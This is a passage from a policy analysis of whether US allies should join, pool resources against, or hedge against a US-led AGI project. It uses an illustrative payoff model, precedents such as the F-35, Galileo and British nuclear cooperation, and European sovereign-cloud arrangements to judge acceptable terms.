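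*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a more general reason to settle terms early. It argues that the United States and China might agree to share power while neither knows who will win, since each would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no incentive to share. This argument is less helpful to allies, because the United States may fear losing to China but has little fear of losing to Germany or Japan, so it has no similar reason to insure itself by making a deal with them. Allies can instead offer a better chance of beating China, but only until the race is over.

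Allies could also pool their bargaining power without pooling their research. *The Future’s Not Set*, by the blogger guywj, discusses Judith Dada's proposal to use Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, German industrial data and other national strengths as joint leverage in negotiating for American models. This would cost far less than building a rival, and no member would have to negotiate with Washington alone. But Washington could offer one member a private deal, which would leave the others with less to bargain with.

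### An illustrative calculation

These arguments pull in different directions, and a simple example helps to show which disagreements matter. The example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented units of national benefit, not estimates:

- Access to a frontier model is worth 100, and the best fallback is worth 20.
- Joining the American project costs 5 in concessions.
- If Washington cuts the ally off after its hospitals and offices have come to depend on the model, the ally drops to the fallback and loses a further 60 through disruption.
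- A pooled effort costs 20 and has a 30 per cent chance of producing a frontier model. If it fails, the ally has only the fallback.

Let *q* be the probability of a cutoff. An ally that joins gets 100 if access continues and 20 − 60 = −40 if it doesn't, and loses 5 either way. On average it gets 100(1 − *q*) − 40*q* − 5 = 95 − 140*q*. An ally that pools gets 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 − 20 = 24, whatever Washington does. Joining is therefore better than pooling if *q* is below 71/140, or about 51 per cent.

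The ally could also join and spend 8 on a backup, such as a weaker model on its own computers that could take over at short notice. In the example, the backup prevents all the disruption but does not replace the frontier model. The ally then gets 100(1 − *q*) + 20*q* − 13, or 87 − 80*q*.

| Chance of a cutoff | Join without a backup | Join with a backup | Pool | Refuse and use the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
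| 5% | 88 | 83 | 24 | 20 |
| 10% | 81 | 79 | 24 | 20 |
| 30% | 53 | 63 | 24 | 20 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 | 24 | 20 |
| 80% | −17 | 23 | 24 | 20 |

A backup is worth having once *q* exceeds 8/60, or about 13 per cent. Joining with a backup remains the best choice until *q* reaches about 79 per cent, when pooling becomes better. So two governments could disagree strongly about American reliability, with one putting the chance of a cutoff at 20 per cent and the other at 70, and still make the same choice.

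These probabilities cover the whole life of an agreement, not a single year. If the risk were the same each year for ten years, 13 per cent overall would mean about 1.4 per cent a year, and 79 per cent would mean about 14 per cent. A cabinet that considered Washington very dependable in any one year might therefore still want a backup for the decade.

Building alone could compete with the other options only if it were much more promising than it looks. Suppose a single country paid the full bill of 40 and had a 10 per cent chance of success. It would end up with 10 + 18 − 40 = −12, far worse than if it had refused the American offer and done nothing. National projects like South Korea's make more sense as backups than as attempts to reach the frontier.

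### Changing the numbers

None of the inputs is known, so the table below shows how far each would have to move to change the choice. Each row changes one input and holds the others fixed.

| Change | Join without a backup | Join with a backup | Best choice above that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 13% | 13–79% | Pool |
| Pooling succeeds half the time | Below 13% | 13–59% | Pool |
| Pooling succeeds one time in five | Below 13% | 13–84% | Refuse |
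| The fallback is worth 70 | Below 13% | 13–57% | Refuse |
| Allies get a weaker American model, worth 70 | Below 13% | 13–66% | Pool |
| Joining costs 40 in concessions | Below 13% | 13–35% | Pool |
| The backup costs 20 | Below 33% | 33–64% | Pool |
| The backup prevents only half the disruption | Below 27% | 27–57% | Pool |

Joining with a backup is the best choice over a wide range in most of these cases, but only if the backup is fairly cheap. If it cost more than about 30, the best choice would always be either full dependence or a pooled project. The backup would also help less if the cutoff came during a wave of cyberattacks that only a frontier model could stop.

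South Korea's spending suggests that a partial backup can be much cheaper than a place in a pooled project. Its new frontier project will cost the government about $3.5 billion next year, while a one-tenth share of Leicht's $500 billion allied project would cost $50 billion. But Korean officials do not claim that their models could replace the best American ones, so this money probably buys less protection than the 8 units in the example.

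In the example, pooling beats refusing by only 4 units, and falls behind if its chance of success drops from 30 per cent to below 25 per cent. It also stops being worthwhile once the fallback is worth more than a third of frontier access, because success would then add too little. Good open-weight models therefore make an ally less dependent on Washington, but also weaken the case for building a rival.

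Demanding terms for joining help pooling most. The 5 units of concessions might account for a financial contribution and tighter security rules, but not for an obligation to stop developing large models, which could also remove the ally's backup. For an ally that puts the chance of a cutoff at 50 per cent, losing the backup would reduce the value of joining from 47 to 25, a loss more than four times as large as the concessions.

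### How likely is a cutoff?

The June ban is a poor guide to *q* because the example assumes a lasting cutoff, while the ban lasted eighteen days and most allied users switched to other models. Leicht argues in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that the risk depends on what Washington thinks AI is for. If it sees AI mainly as a weapon, it will share the best models only with countries that are useful and can keep secrets. If it sees AI more like oil, it will want to sell as much as possible. It might also sell selectively, in return for political loyalty.

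Commercial suppliers have a financial reason to keep selling to allies. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says that 80 per cent of its consumer use is outside the United States, so it would lose most of its consumer business under a lasting ban on foreign access. An AGI project under federal control would have less financial reason to keep serving allies, especially if defence agencies paid for it. Allies would therefore probably face a higher risk of being cut off from an AGI project than from the commercial suppliers they use now.

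Washington can also exert pressure without ending access. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes a complete cutoff from higher prices and from a squeeze on supply, in which a provider diverts computing power to other customers or to its own training runs. An ally can deal with higher prices by making it easy to switch suppliers. A squeeze is harder to avoid because nobody can stockpile a model's output. Leicht suggests that European governments could prepare for a complete cutoff by keeping a developer such as Mistral going as a shared backup, even if its models were not the best.

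In the example, quietly reducing the value of access from 100 to 80 would harm the ally less than a complete cutoff. But the supplier could do it much more often, and the ally would struggle to prove that it was deliberate.

### What the example leaves out

American retaliation would make pooling less attractive. In his interview with Reed, Leicht listed tariffs on unrelated goods and less intelligence-sharing, including on Ukraine, as possible responses to an allied frontier project. He does not think any clever AI policy could prevent them. Brookings adds that Washington could use Section 232, the law that allows tariffs on national security grounds, against allied chips and chipmaking equipment. If an ally lost more than 4 units to retaliation, pooling would be worse than refusing, with everything else unchanged.

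Pooling is also less independent of Washington than a fixed value of 24 implies because, as *Challenges to Chokepoints* points out, allies would still depend on foreign hardware and maintenance. If Washington restricted chips along with models, the pooled project would be most likely to fail in the circumstances that made allies want it.

Governments that wait to see whether Washington is reliable may find that pooling is no longer worthwhile by the time they know. Leicht would have allies try to integrate with the United States first and build their own model only if that failed, but he also expects the cost of a frontier project to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. That is a fifth of his $500 billion estimate, and raising the cost of pooling in the example by a fifth, from 20 to 24, makes it only as good as doing nothing. Abecassis and colleagues also want allies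 to act together before their disadvantages become permanent.

A similar problem affects allies that join. When it signs, an ally may correctly put the risk of a cutoff at 5 per cent and decide not to buy a backup. Ten years later, with American AI far ahead and allied factories less important, the risk may be 50 per cent. A backup would then be very valuable, but the ally might no longer have the engineers to build one. The example does not count the value of keeping those engineers employed while the risk is low.

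The largest omission is the danger of the technology itself. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the decision to back a superpower the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war with its rival. Even then, the junior partner would have no recourse if the superpower violated its sovereignty. This analysis assumes that AI will automate AI research, so that the leader's advantage keeps growing. If progress levels off before that, the outcome is much harder to predict.

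Refusing to join would not protect an ally if the Americans lost control of their AI, so that danger affects the choice only if the ally can make such a disaster more or less likely. Belfield thinks allied participation would help, because the project would have to explain its decisions to several governments and an American president would find it harder to prepare a surprise attack in secret. He compares an allied project with a private one and a purely American one on seven criteria. He ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate.

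Even a small effect on safety could outweigh the other numbers. If an ally would lose 1,000 units in a disaster, and joining made one a percentage point less likely, that alone would be worth 10 units, more than the price of the backup. If a pooled project added another competitor to the race and made a disaster a percentage point more likely, the ally would lose 10 units on average. But an ally with no vote might have no effect on safety at all, and its presence would then only make the American project look more legitimate.

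### Partners and an expulsion: the F-35

The F-35 fighter programme shows that allies will pay for a junior role when the product is good and the alternatives are worse. Washington kept the more advanced F-22 for itself, yet eight countries invested in developing the F-35 and accepted unequal tiers of partnership. The Department of Defense (2019) instead lists Japan and South Korea as customers that bought the aircraft through American military sales. They got the fighter without helping to pay for its development. That may interest a finance ministry choosing between investing in an AGI project and buying access later.

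Turkey, by contrast, lost its place in the F-35 programme. According to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*, Turkey became a development partner in 2002, committed $175 million and planned to buy 100 aircraft. Its companies came to make more than 900 components. Turkey then bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles, and Washington announced its removal from the programme in July 2019, five days after the first shipment arrived. The Pentagon feared the missile system would help Russia gather information about the F-35. Turkey disputed this and proposed a joint technical group to study the problem, but Washington refused.

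Courthouse News reported at the time that Turkey stood to lose $9 billion in future earnings from parts. Its place in the supply chain had not protected it. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2020) records that Congress restricted deliveries to Turkey and put savings from the programme towards finding other suppliers and adapting Turkey's aircraft for the US Air Force. Leicht's advice to control a bottleneck works only if the Americans cannot replace the supplier. They evidently thought they could replace Turkish manufacturers, but replacing ASML would be far harder.

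On 1 December 2026 President Trump said that Turkey would get F-35s after all because it had agreed to give up the Russian missiles, but Defense Secretary Hegseth said that he and the secretary of state would first have to confirm that the missiles were gone. Enikos' *Τουρκικά ΜΜΕ για F-35* (2026) explains that a 2019 American law forbids transferring any F-35 to Turkey until the two secretaries certify this to Congress in writing.

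Turkey had clear warnings before its expulsion, so an ally can reduce the risk of a cutoff by its own conduct. But to be readmitted, Turkey would have to give up an important alternative to American equipment. An AGI project could impose the same kind of condition, for example by requiring members to remove Chinese open-weight models from their government networks. A member that agreed would be less likely to lose access, but a cutoff would harm it more because it would have fewer alternatives.

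### A second system beside the first: Galileo

The example does not at first seem to explain why Europe built Galileo, since the American GPS signal was free for civilians and a lasting cutoff in Europe was unlikely. Europeans still went ahead in 2002, and Galileo began its first services in 2016.

The technical odds were much better than for frontier AI, since Europeans already knew how to build and launch satellites. If pooling in the example had a 90 per cent chance of success, it would be worth 72 and would beat joining with a backup once the risk of a cutoff passed about 19 per cent. Europe was also paying for benefits that the example leaves out, including contracts for its space industry and a secure signal under its own control.

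Europeans still use GPS alongside Galileo. In 2004 the EU and the United States agreed to make the two systems compatible, and most modern phones use both. Galileo is therefore more an expensive backup than a refusal to depend on America. Offices might likewise use the American AI model on ordinary days and switch to an allied one if the American one failed. But a phone can easily combine signals from both systems, whereas a hospital would have to test its software on two models and keep both up to date.

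Galileo also shows that partners in a pooled project can exclude each other. Britain helped to pay for it as an EU member, then lost access to the secure signal and the related contracts when it left the EU. A British government considering an allied AI project might reasonably ask what would happen if it fell out with Brussels, and estimate that risk separately.

### Building first and joining later: the British bomb

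Britain has both built nuclear weapons itself and been a junior partner to the United States. After an American law ended their wartime cooperation in 1946, Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The two governments agreed to resume cooperation in 1958. The Straits Times uses the case to argue that control over a technology depends partly on whether others can develop it themselves.

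Washington changed its mind partly because it wanted closer scientific cooperation with its allies after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The bomb also mattered, because Britain had more to contribute once it had its own weapons, and refusing to cooperate could no longer stop it from getting them.

Building its own nuclear weapons did not make Britain independent in the long run. As Belfield notes, its nuclear submarines carried American Polaris missiles and now carry American Trident missiles. Britain used its own programme to get a better junior role. The programme's success lowered the risk of a later cutoff and improved what Britain received.

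Allies might find it hard to repeat with AI what Britain did with the bomb. The British bomb was useful even though the Americans had more and better ones, because a country needs only enough weapons to deter an attack. A model that is well behind may not deter anything, and its owners would have to keep spending to stop it from falling further behind. Washington would also have less reason to share with a country if it could learn nothing new from that country's best model.

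A junior partner might also find it harder to bring knowledge home. British scientists returned from the Manhattan Project knowing much of what they needed. Leicht thinks that former employees of American developers could likewise bring techniques to an allied project when they change jobs, but he expects this to become harder as companies compartmentalize their research. A secret federal project would make it much harder still. Its leaders would also worry about spies, and Belfield recalls that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen.

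### Which conditions fit which ally?

A junior role without a backup suits a country that trusts Washington, can switch back to older methods cheaply, or could not build a useful backup at a reasonable price. A small state under military threat might also accept one because losing American protection would hurt it more than losing an American model. The Baltic states are the closest example. They could still reduce the risk by sharing a European backup instead of paying for their own.

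Japan and South Korea fit the case for joining the American project while keeping a backup. Both would suffer badly from American retaliation, so they have strong reasons to avoid a rival project, and both are already funding domestic models. South Korea's memory chips and Japan's chipmaking materials are harder to replace than Turkey's aircraft parts, which should lower the risk of a cutoff for some years. Chatham House puts Japan among the countries that can hedge because they face no immediate threat to their existence. This seems to understate the threat from three nuclear-armed rivals nearby, but that threat is a reason for Japan to stay in the American project, not to give up its backup.

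Britain would gain a lot from joining, because it has researchers and testers the project could use. Leicht thinks Britain is the ally most likely to satisfy Washington on security. Its backup is weaker than Japan's or South Korea's, because the Sovereign AI Unit is not funding a general model. Britain would therefore benefit more from guaranteed continued access, or a reliable European or Canadian substitute, than from a larger share of the project's contracts.

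Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries could also join and keep a backup, perhaps a shared one through Mistral. The Dutch have the most bargaining power because of ASML, and should use it before signing. Poland has less bargaining power and needs American protection more, so it might accept a higher risk of a cutoff than the Dutch would.

France has the strongest case for pooling. It relies less on American protection than its neighbours, already has a national developer and is more likely to see the loss of autonomy from joining as a serious drawback. If French ministers valued that loss at 40 units instead of 5, pooling would become their best choice once the risk of a cutoff passed 35 per cent. Canada may also be moving towards pooling, since its relations with Washington are already bad and further retaliation might change less. Leicht also counts Australia among the likely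 founders of an allied project, but Australia's defence ties with the United States make that more doubtful.

France and Canada cannot decide without considering the other allies, because the pooled project's chance of success depends on who else takes part. Each ally that accepts a junior role takes money, chip suppliers or researchers away from the project. In the example, the project becomes worse than doing nothing if its chance of success falls by a little over five percentage points. Washington would not have to persuade every ally to join, since a good offer to Japan, the Netherlands or Britain might be enough to make France reconsider.

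## What do sovereign cloud offers show about acceptable terms?

European governments already depend on American technology that they don't control, and have spent several years bargaining over the terms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to the chairman of a French parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). All three now sell or support sovereign clouds, which aim to keep data and operations under the control of the customer's country even though the technology is foreign. Because governments have paid for these services, their choices are useful evidence of the terms they might accept from an American AGI project.

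### Reading the data and stopping the service

The US government can order an American cloud company to hand over a customer's data or to stop serving that customer. These powers come from different laws, and a product that protects against one may do little against the other.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities compel a provider to disclose communications and records in its possession, custody or control, wherever it stores them (Richard 2025, *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*). Storing data in Germany therefore doesn't shield it from the Act if an American company controls the servers. A US judge must first issue a warrant, which requires reasonable grounds to think the data could be evidence of a crime under American jurisdiction. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect foreigners' data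 from American providers without such a warrant. A ministry with secrets has more reason to worry about Section 702, which exists to gather intelligence.

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without French agreement, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. The question concerned data from UGAP, which buys for French schools and town halls, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes him as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

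Microsoft says it has rarely had to carry out the legal duty Carniaux described. In May 2026 Corine de Bilbao, who heads Microsoft France, told the National Assembly's inquiry under oath that Microsoft had never given a French public body's data to a foreign government. She mentioned one case in three years, which involved a private company. But when the inquiry's rapporteur asked repeatedly whether Microsoft would have to comply once it had lost every appeal, de Bilbao did not answer yes or no. Google's representative said his company obeyed the courts of every country where it worked.

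Encryption protects stored files well if the customer holds the only keys, because the provider then has nothing readable to hand over. But a computer normally has to decrypt a file to process it, so a ministry that wanted an AI model to read its documents would also need confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide the data from the machine's operator.

The best-known case of a lost service involves the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft denies ever suspending services to the court, and de Bilbao repeated the denial under oath. The report and the denial could both be accurate,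 since Microsoft could have kept serving the court while Khan lost his email account. It is still disputed who closed the account and on whose instructions.

The later case of Nicolas Guillou, a French ICC judge under American sanctions, is clearer. Google's representative confirmed to the French inquiry that Guillou could not open a Gmail account even as a private individual. Sanctions, rather than the CLOUD Act, cut him off, just as export controls cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026.

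De Bilbao called a general shutdown "suicidal" for a company with so much invested in Europe. Reiners also thinks European fears are overblown, because Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than making its most profitable companies switch off their services. This is a good argument about whole countries, but it is much weaker for a single judge or agency, because Microsoft or Google would lose negligible revenue by closing one account.

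### Three ways to keep American technology at a distance

Amazon owns and runs a separate European cloud, while Microsoft mainly offers promises about its ordinary cloud. S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence and electronics group Thales, runs Google's technology.

| | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Microsoft's European commitments | S3NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Amazon, through a German parent company | Microsoft | Thales has control; Google has an observer without a vote |
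| Staff | EU residents working for Amazon | Microsoft's own, with a European board for its data centres | S3NS employees in France |
| Encryption keys | The customer can hold them | The customer can hold them | S3NS or the customer |
| Updates | Amazon writes and installs them | Microsoft writes and installs them | Google writes them; S3NS checks and installs them |
| Exposure to US orders | Probable, through the American owner | Direct | Low for data, but Washington could stop Google's updates |
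| If the supplier withdraws | Twelve months' notice and a copy of the source code | A court challenge and a backup copy of the code | The existing software keeps running for a time |

Amazon opened its sovereign cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) describes German companies led by EU citizens, with an advisory board on which Amazon employees hold three of the five seats. Amazon says the cloud could run indefinitely if Europe lost its connections to the rest of the world, and that authorised staff in the EU could use a replica of the source code to maintain it.

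An American order would be a harder problem than a broken cable, however, because it could forbid Amazon's German subsidiary to work. Amazon also promises its customers twelve months' notice before it ends any service, but that promise does not bind the US government, and in June Anthropic had only hours to comply. Amazon's representative told the French inquiry that a Dutch justice ministry study had examined events that could interrupt the new cloud and judged them improbable.

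In April 2025, Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European services, and to keep backup code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it lost. These promises cover the most customers because they apply to an ordinary cloud that governments already use, but they change the least. For customers who want more, Microsoft sells software that runs on their own machines with no connection to the company. Google has a similar product, which its representative said nobody could disconnect because it was already disconnected.

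S3NS gives Europeans the most control of the three. It employs nearly 200 people in France, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Google's updates go through a checking stage that Thales controls, according to Cloud Landscape's *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*, an unofficial catalogue. Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's technology in the same way, and Microsoft owns no shares in it. Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, is the equivalent for Germany's public administration.

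All of these companies still need American engineers to develop the product. According to an unofficial assessment by Abilian, S3NS could run on its licensed copy if Google withdrew, while customers looked for an alternative, but its autonomy is limited. A French deputy argued more sharply, in a written question to the Assemblée nationale, that Bleu and S3NS look French but remain dependent on American technology.

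### What the certificates require

France has set out its preferences in a certification called SecNumCloud. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, oversees audits against nearly 1,200 requirements, according to OVHcloud's *SNC Cloud Platform Achieves SecNumCloud Qualification, General Availability Now for Customers*. Some are technical, such as isolating the system, and others are operational, such as allowing only the certified provider to work on the machines. The legal requirements aim to ensure that only European law applies, and limit non-European shareholders to 24 per cent each and 39 per cent together. Providers must also make it possible for customers to leave.

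Amazon, Microsoft and Google cannot meet the ownership rules, but a service built on their technology can qualify if a company that meets the rules runs it. S3NS qualified in December 2025, and Bleu was still waiting in May 2026.

A 2024 French law requires certified clouds for the state's sensitive data, and the government issued the implementing decree on 14 April 2026. A separate senator's bill originally proposed similar protection for all public data, including that of local councils. Richard, who examined the bill for the Senate's law committee, warned that it could break world trade rules against discrimination and that certified services cost 25 to 40 per cent more than the same provider's ordinary ones. The committee limited the requirement to sensitive data, exempted towns of fewer than 30,000 people, allowed waivers and delayed the start until 2030. The Senate passed the bill,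 and it had reached the National Assembly's law committee by February 2026, according to Clever Cloud (2026), a French provider that testified there.

When the EU buys cloud services for its own institutions, it rates them on a scale of Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels, from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4 (full European control). ITPro's *European Commission awards digital sovereignty contracts, backs Google Cloud involvement* reports that bidders in a recent tender had to reach SEAL-2, which requires a service to comply with EU law without customers having to add their own technical protections. Most winners reached SEAL-3, which also requires the service to withstand disruption by non-EU suppliers.

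SEALs do not yet bind national governments. The Commission plans to publish a revised version based on the tender. Its separate proposal for European hosting of the most sensitive public applications still needs legislation.

### Who bought what

In April 2026, the Commission awarded its contracts, worth up to €180 million over six years, to four groups. Three are led by or built around European providers such as OVHcloud, Scaleway and StackIT. The fourth, led by Belgium's Proximus, uses S3NS, which relies on Google's technology. The Commission defended this choice, arguing that non-European technology could meet the minimum level within a strict framework. LeMagIT's *Cloud souverain* explains that the Commission chose several suppliers so that services could continue if one failed.

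S3NS has been slower to attract French public bodies. LeMagIT's *Cloud public* reports that S3NS had 68 customers in February, about half of them still trying out the service, and that a fifth were from the public sector. Customers included France Travail, the state employment service, and EDF, the state-owned electricity company. S3NS's prices were about 20 per cent above Google's own.

Germany has been more accepting of American ownership. Its digital minister and its research minister both welcomed Amazon's new cloud, and a medical university in Brandenburg was among the first customers. Claudia Plattner, who heads the country's cybersecurity agency, wants to strengthen European suppliers and adapt foreign products so that Germans can use them independently. The German armed forces' IT company chose Google's disconnected cloud in 2025. Ministers and officials from Belgium, Finland, Italy,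 Estonia and several other countries also praised Amazon's cloud in the company's announcement, but such praise is much weaker evidence than a contract.

Some public bodies have gone further and chosen to replace Microsoft services. The French health data platform, which had relied on Microsoft, chose Scaleway in 2026, according to a witness in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2026). The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in 2025. The ICC decided that year to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source package. All three could find a tolerable substitute, which an ally might not have for an AGI.

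French spending suggests that most buyers do not insist on the strictest terms. In 2025 public bodies bought €84 million of cloud services through UGAP, and 69 per cent of that went to European operators, according to a government answer to the Assemblée nationale. Only €22 million went to certified services, so buyers spent more on European clouds without the certificate, about €36 million, than on those with it. UGAP is only one purchasing channel, and these figures predate the decree.

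### The terms that governments accepted

France and the Commission have both accepted American technology on condition that Europeans operate it and the American supplier has no vote in the operating company. German buyers have sometimes accepted American ownership too, in return for local staff and data centres. In each case the strict conditions apply mainly to sensitive work. Governments seem willing to pay roughly 20 to 40 per cent more for them there, but have not tried to impose that cost on every small town.

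None of these contracts appears to give a government any say over what Google, Microsoft or Amazon develops next. Thales can refuse an update, but it cannot tell Google to write a different one. That makes the buyers junior partners under the definition used for an AGI project. They accepted this because they wanted secure use of the product more than influence over its design.

Buyers also have to check who defines "sovereign". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies selling "sovereign" AI can define sovereignty themselves. Amazon, for example, wrote its own sovereignty framework for its European cloud and had an outside auditor validate it. France and the EU instead wrote their own tests, which is why Amazon's German companies do not qualify for France's SecNumCloud, regardless of how many Europeans they employ.

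Yew and colleagues compare these deals with the oil concessions of the twentieth century, in which Western companies controlled production on Middle Eastern territory. They admit that the parallel is imperfect, since the oil was already in the host country whereas AI companies bring the resource with them. They recommend measuring how much technology a deal transfers, which would be useful for an AGI project too. Thales engineers have learned from Google how to run a very large cloud, but an ally that only hosted an American model might learn little about training the next one.

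### Would the same terms work for a frontier model?

Frontier models are harder to find in the strictest sovereign clouds than in the ordinary American clouds that Europeans use, where they are easily available. Amazon's European cloud includes Bedrock, a service that offers models from various developers, according to Constellation Research's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud available with EU AWS Local Zones on deck*. Amazon's launch announcement names Mistral as a partner but no American frontier model. None of the S3NS services that LeMagIT described in February was a large language model, though Google's representative promised in May that a wider catalogue would include AI. OVHcloud does not expect to offer AI chips on its newest certified platform until the end of February 2027.

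SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025 that they would offer OpenAI's models to German officials through Delos, starting in 2026. It is unclear whether the service is running or which models it would include. There is no public sign that the most powerful restricted models, such as Mythos 5.1, run in any SecNumCloud-certified cloud.

Losing updates would also affect a cloud and a model differently. S3NS could store files and run programs for months without Google's updates, although unrepaired security flaws would gradually make it dangerous. A stored model would keep its abilities too, so a tax office could go on using it to answer letters, but like a stored open-weight model it would soon be a poor defence against hackers with newer models. Twelve months' notice would be generous for moving files to another provider but too short for building a replacement for an AGI.

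The owner may also refuse to send the weights abroad, because anyone who stole them would need only enough chips to run the model. Stolen cloud source code is less useful, since a thief would still need data centres and thousands of engineers to compete with Amazon. Google already accepts some of the risk of theft. Since 2025 it has offered its Gemini models on disconnected machines in customers' buildings, where hardware can keep the weights encrypted so that customers can use the models without copying them. Washington might allow this for an older AGI while keeping the newest one at home.

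Local staff might help allies less in an AGI project than they do in a cloud service. Amazon lets only EU residents run its European service, which reassures customers worried about American employees reading their data. But the June order covered foreign staff as well as foreign customers. If Amazon had been hosting Fable 5 in Brandenburg, the order would have barred most of the people running it.

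## What minimum terms have allied governments signalled?

No allied government appears to have published its terms for joining an American AGI project. Cloud contracts show what some of them accept from an American supplier. Other clues come from their requests to Washington, their deals on other subjects, and the few terms they have risked something for.

Requests are weak evidence of a minimum, because governments often ask for more than they need and rarely reveal which terms they would reject. The EU joined Pax Silica without the guaranteed access to American chips and models that it had asked for, but only after Washington reassured France about export controls. For that agreement, control of Europe's export rules was closer to a minimum than access to American AI. Access could still become a condition of an agreement that required more of Europe.

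### The terms and the evidence

In the table, "conduct" means that governments have acted as if a term mattered without formally demanding it from Washington.

| Term | Who signalled it, and when | Kind of evidence | What Washington has granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued access | Japan, May 2026; EU, June and July 2026 | Stated | Access for particular organisations, with no lasting guarantee |
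| Notice before withdrawal | France, by implication, June 2026 | Proposed by analysts | Nothing public |
| Pre-release testing | Britain, since 2023 and again in autumn 2026 | Stated, and conduct | Renewed access in October 2026, on unpublished terms |
| Freedom to keep domestic laws | EU, July 2026; Britain, over its digital tax, 2026 | Stated, and conduct | An informal assurance to the EU about chip export controls |
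| Freedom to run independent projects | Japan, South Korea and EU members, 2025–26 | Conduct | No ban, but a draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" |
| Consultation before controls | United Arab Emirates, mid-2026; Germany, less explicitly, June 2026 | Stated | Nothing public |
| Inference on allied soil | France and South Korea, through rules on sensitive public data | Conduct | American companies may host some models abroad |
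| Work for national industry | Japan, 2025; Britain and South Korea, 2026 | Stated, and conduct | Preference for Japanese suppliers where feasible; a scheme for partners' AI companies |
| A share in the gains | Japan, September 2025, for investments in the United States | Conduct, outside frontier AI | Half the proceeds until repayment, then 10 per cent |
| Votes | France, on Pax Silica only, April 2026 | Proposed by analysts for an AGI project | Nothing |

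The EU turned its request for access into policy in July. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, from GMF, a think tank that promotes transatlantic cooperation, says the Commission's action plan on cybersecurity and AI aims to create "structured mechanisms for secure access to advanced AI systems". Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for Mythos that month but already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A second supplier protects the EU if there is trouble at one company, but an American order covering both could still cut off its access.

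During the June ban the Commission also asked for equal treatment, which Washington could grant more easily. On 14 June it warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. The next day Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for tech sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Equal treatment would still let Washington withdraw a dangerous model from everyone, but not return it to American organisations first.

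The United Arab Emirates, a close partner without an American defence treaty, made the clearest request for consultation. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" so that governments applied similar standards to the technology, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Chancellor Merz asked for nearly the same thing at Evian when he called for "intensive co-ordination". Japan's finance minister asked Washington to explain the ban, which is a more modest demand because a government can explain a decision after making it.

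Britain and the EU have both taken some risk to keep their own laws. The EU refused to negotiate its laws during its technology talks in Washington, and Britain has kept its Digital Services Tax. But Britain has offered to discuss the tax, and South Korea has promised to treat American platforms more favourably, so governments may give up some legal freedom for a good enough offer.

Allies have defended their independent projects mainly by funding them. At the Paris technology summit in December, Mistral and ASML announced that they would build computing infrastructure in Europe to train and run advanced models, according to CursDeGuvernare. Ursula von der Leyen said there that the United States and China had both restricted access to leading technologies over the past year. Washington has not forbidden such projects, though Jacob Helberg predicts that they will produce undersized copies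 of last year's breakthroughs, according to consensusdrift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*.

Running a model on allied soil, like using a sovereign cloud, would do more to protect an ally's data than to secure its supply of AI. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that even a site that an ally's own company builds and runs still depends on American chips, models and cloud infrastructure. There is no public sign that Washington has let an ally hold the weights of the most restricted American models.

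Washington has offered allies the most on work for their companies. Its AI export programme gives these companies a place through the "national champions" initiative, according to the Atlantic Council. But GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes an inventory of American-led export packages, so an allied champion would usually be a supplier to one of those packages. Washington gives up little by making this concession, because it ties allied companies more closely to American technology.

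### Terms with no government behind them

No ally appears to have asked publicly for a vote on how Americans train or deploy a frontier model, or for a share of an AGI project's profits. France raised the question of the EU's influence over Pax Silica but did not insist on more. Japan negotiated a return on projects it would finance in the United States, and would presumably want one if it helped pay for an AGI. No government is known to have backed Forethought's proposals for voting rules, kill switches and divided model weights.

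Allies have not asked for votes, but they might still refuse to join without them. Nobody has offered them a project they could vote in, and a government would have little reason to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for a vote. The question would arise only once Washington asked allies for billions of dollars or for limits on their own training runs.

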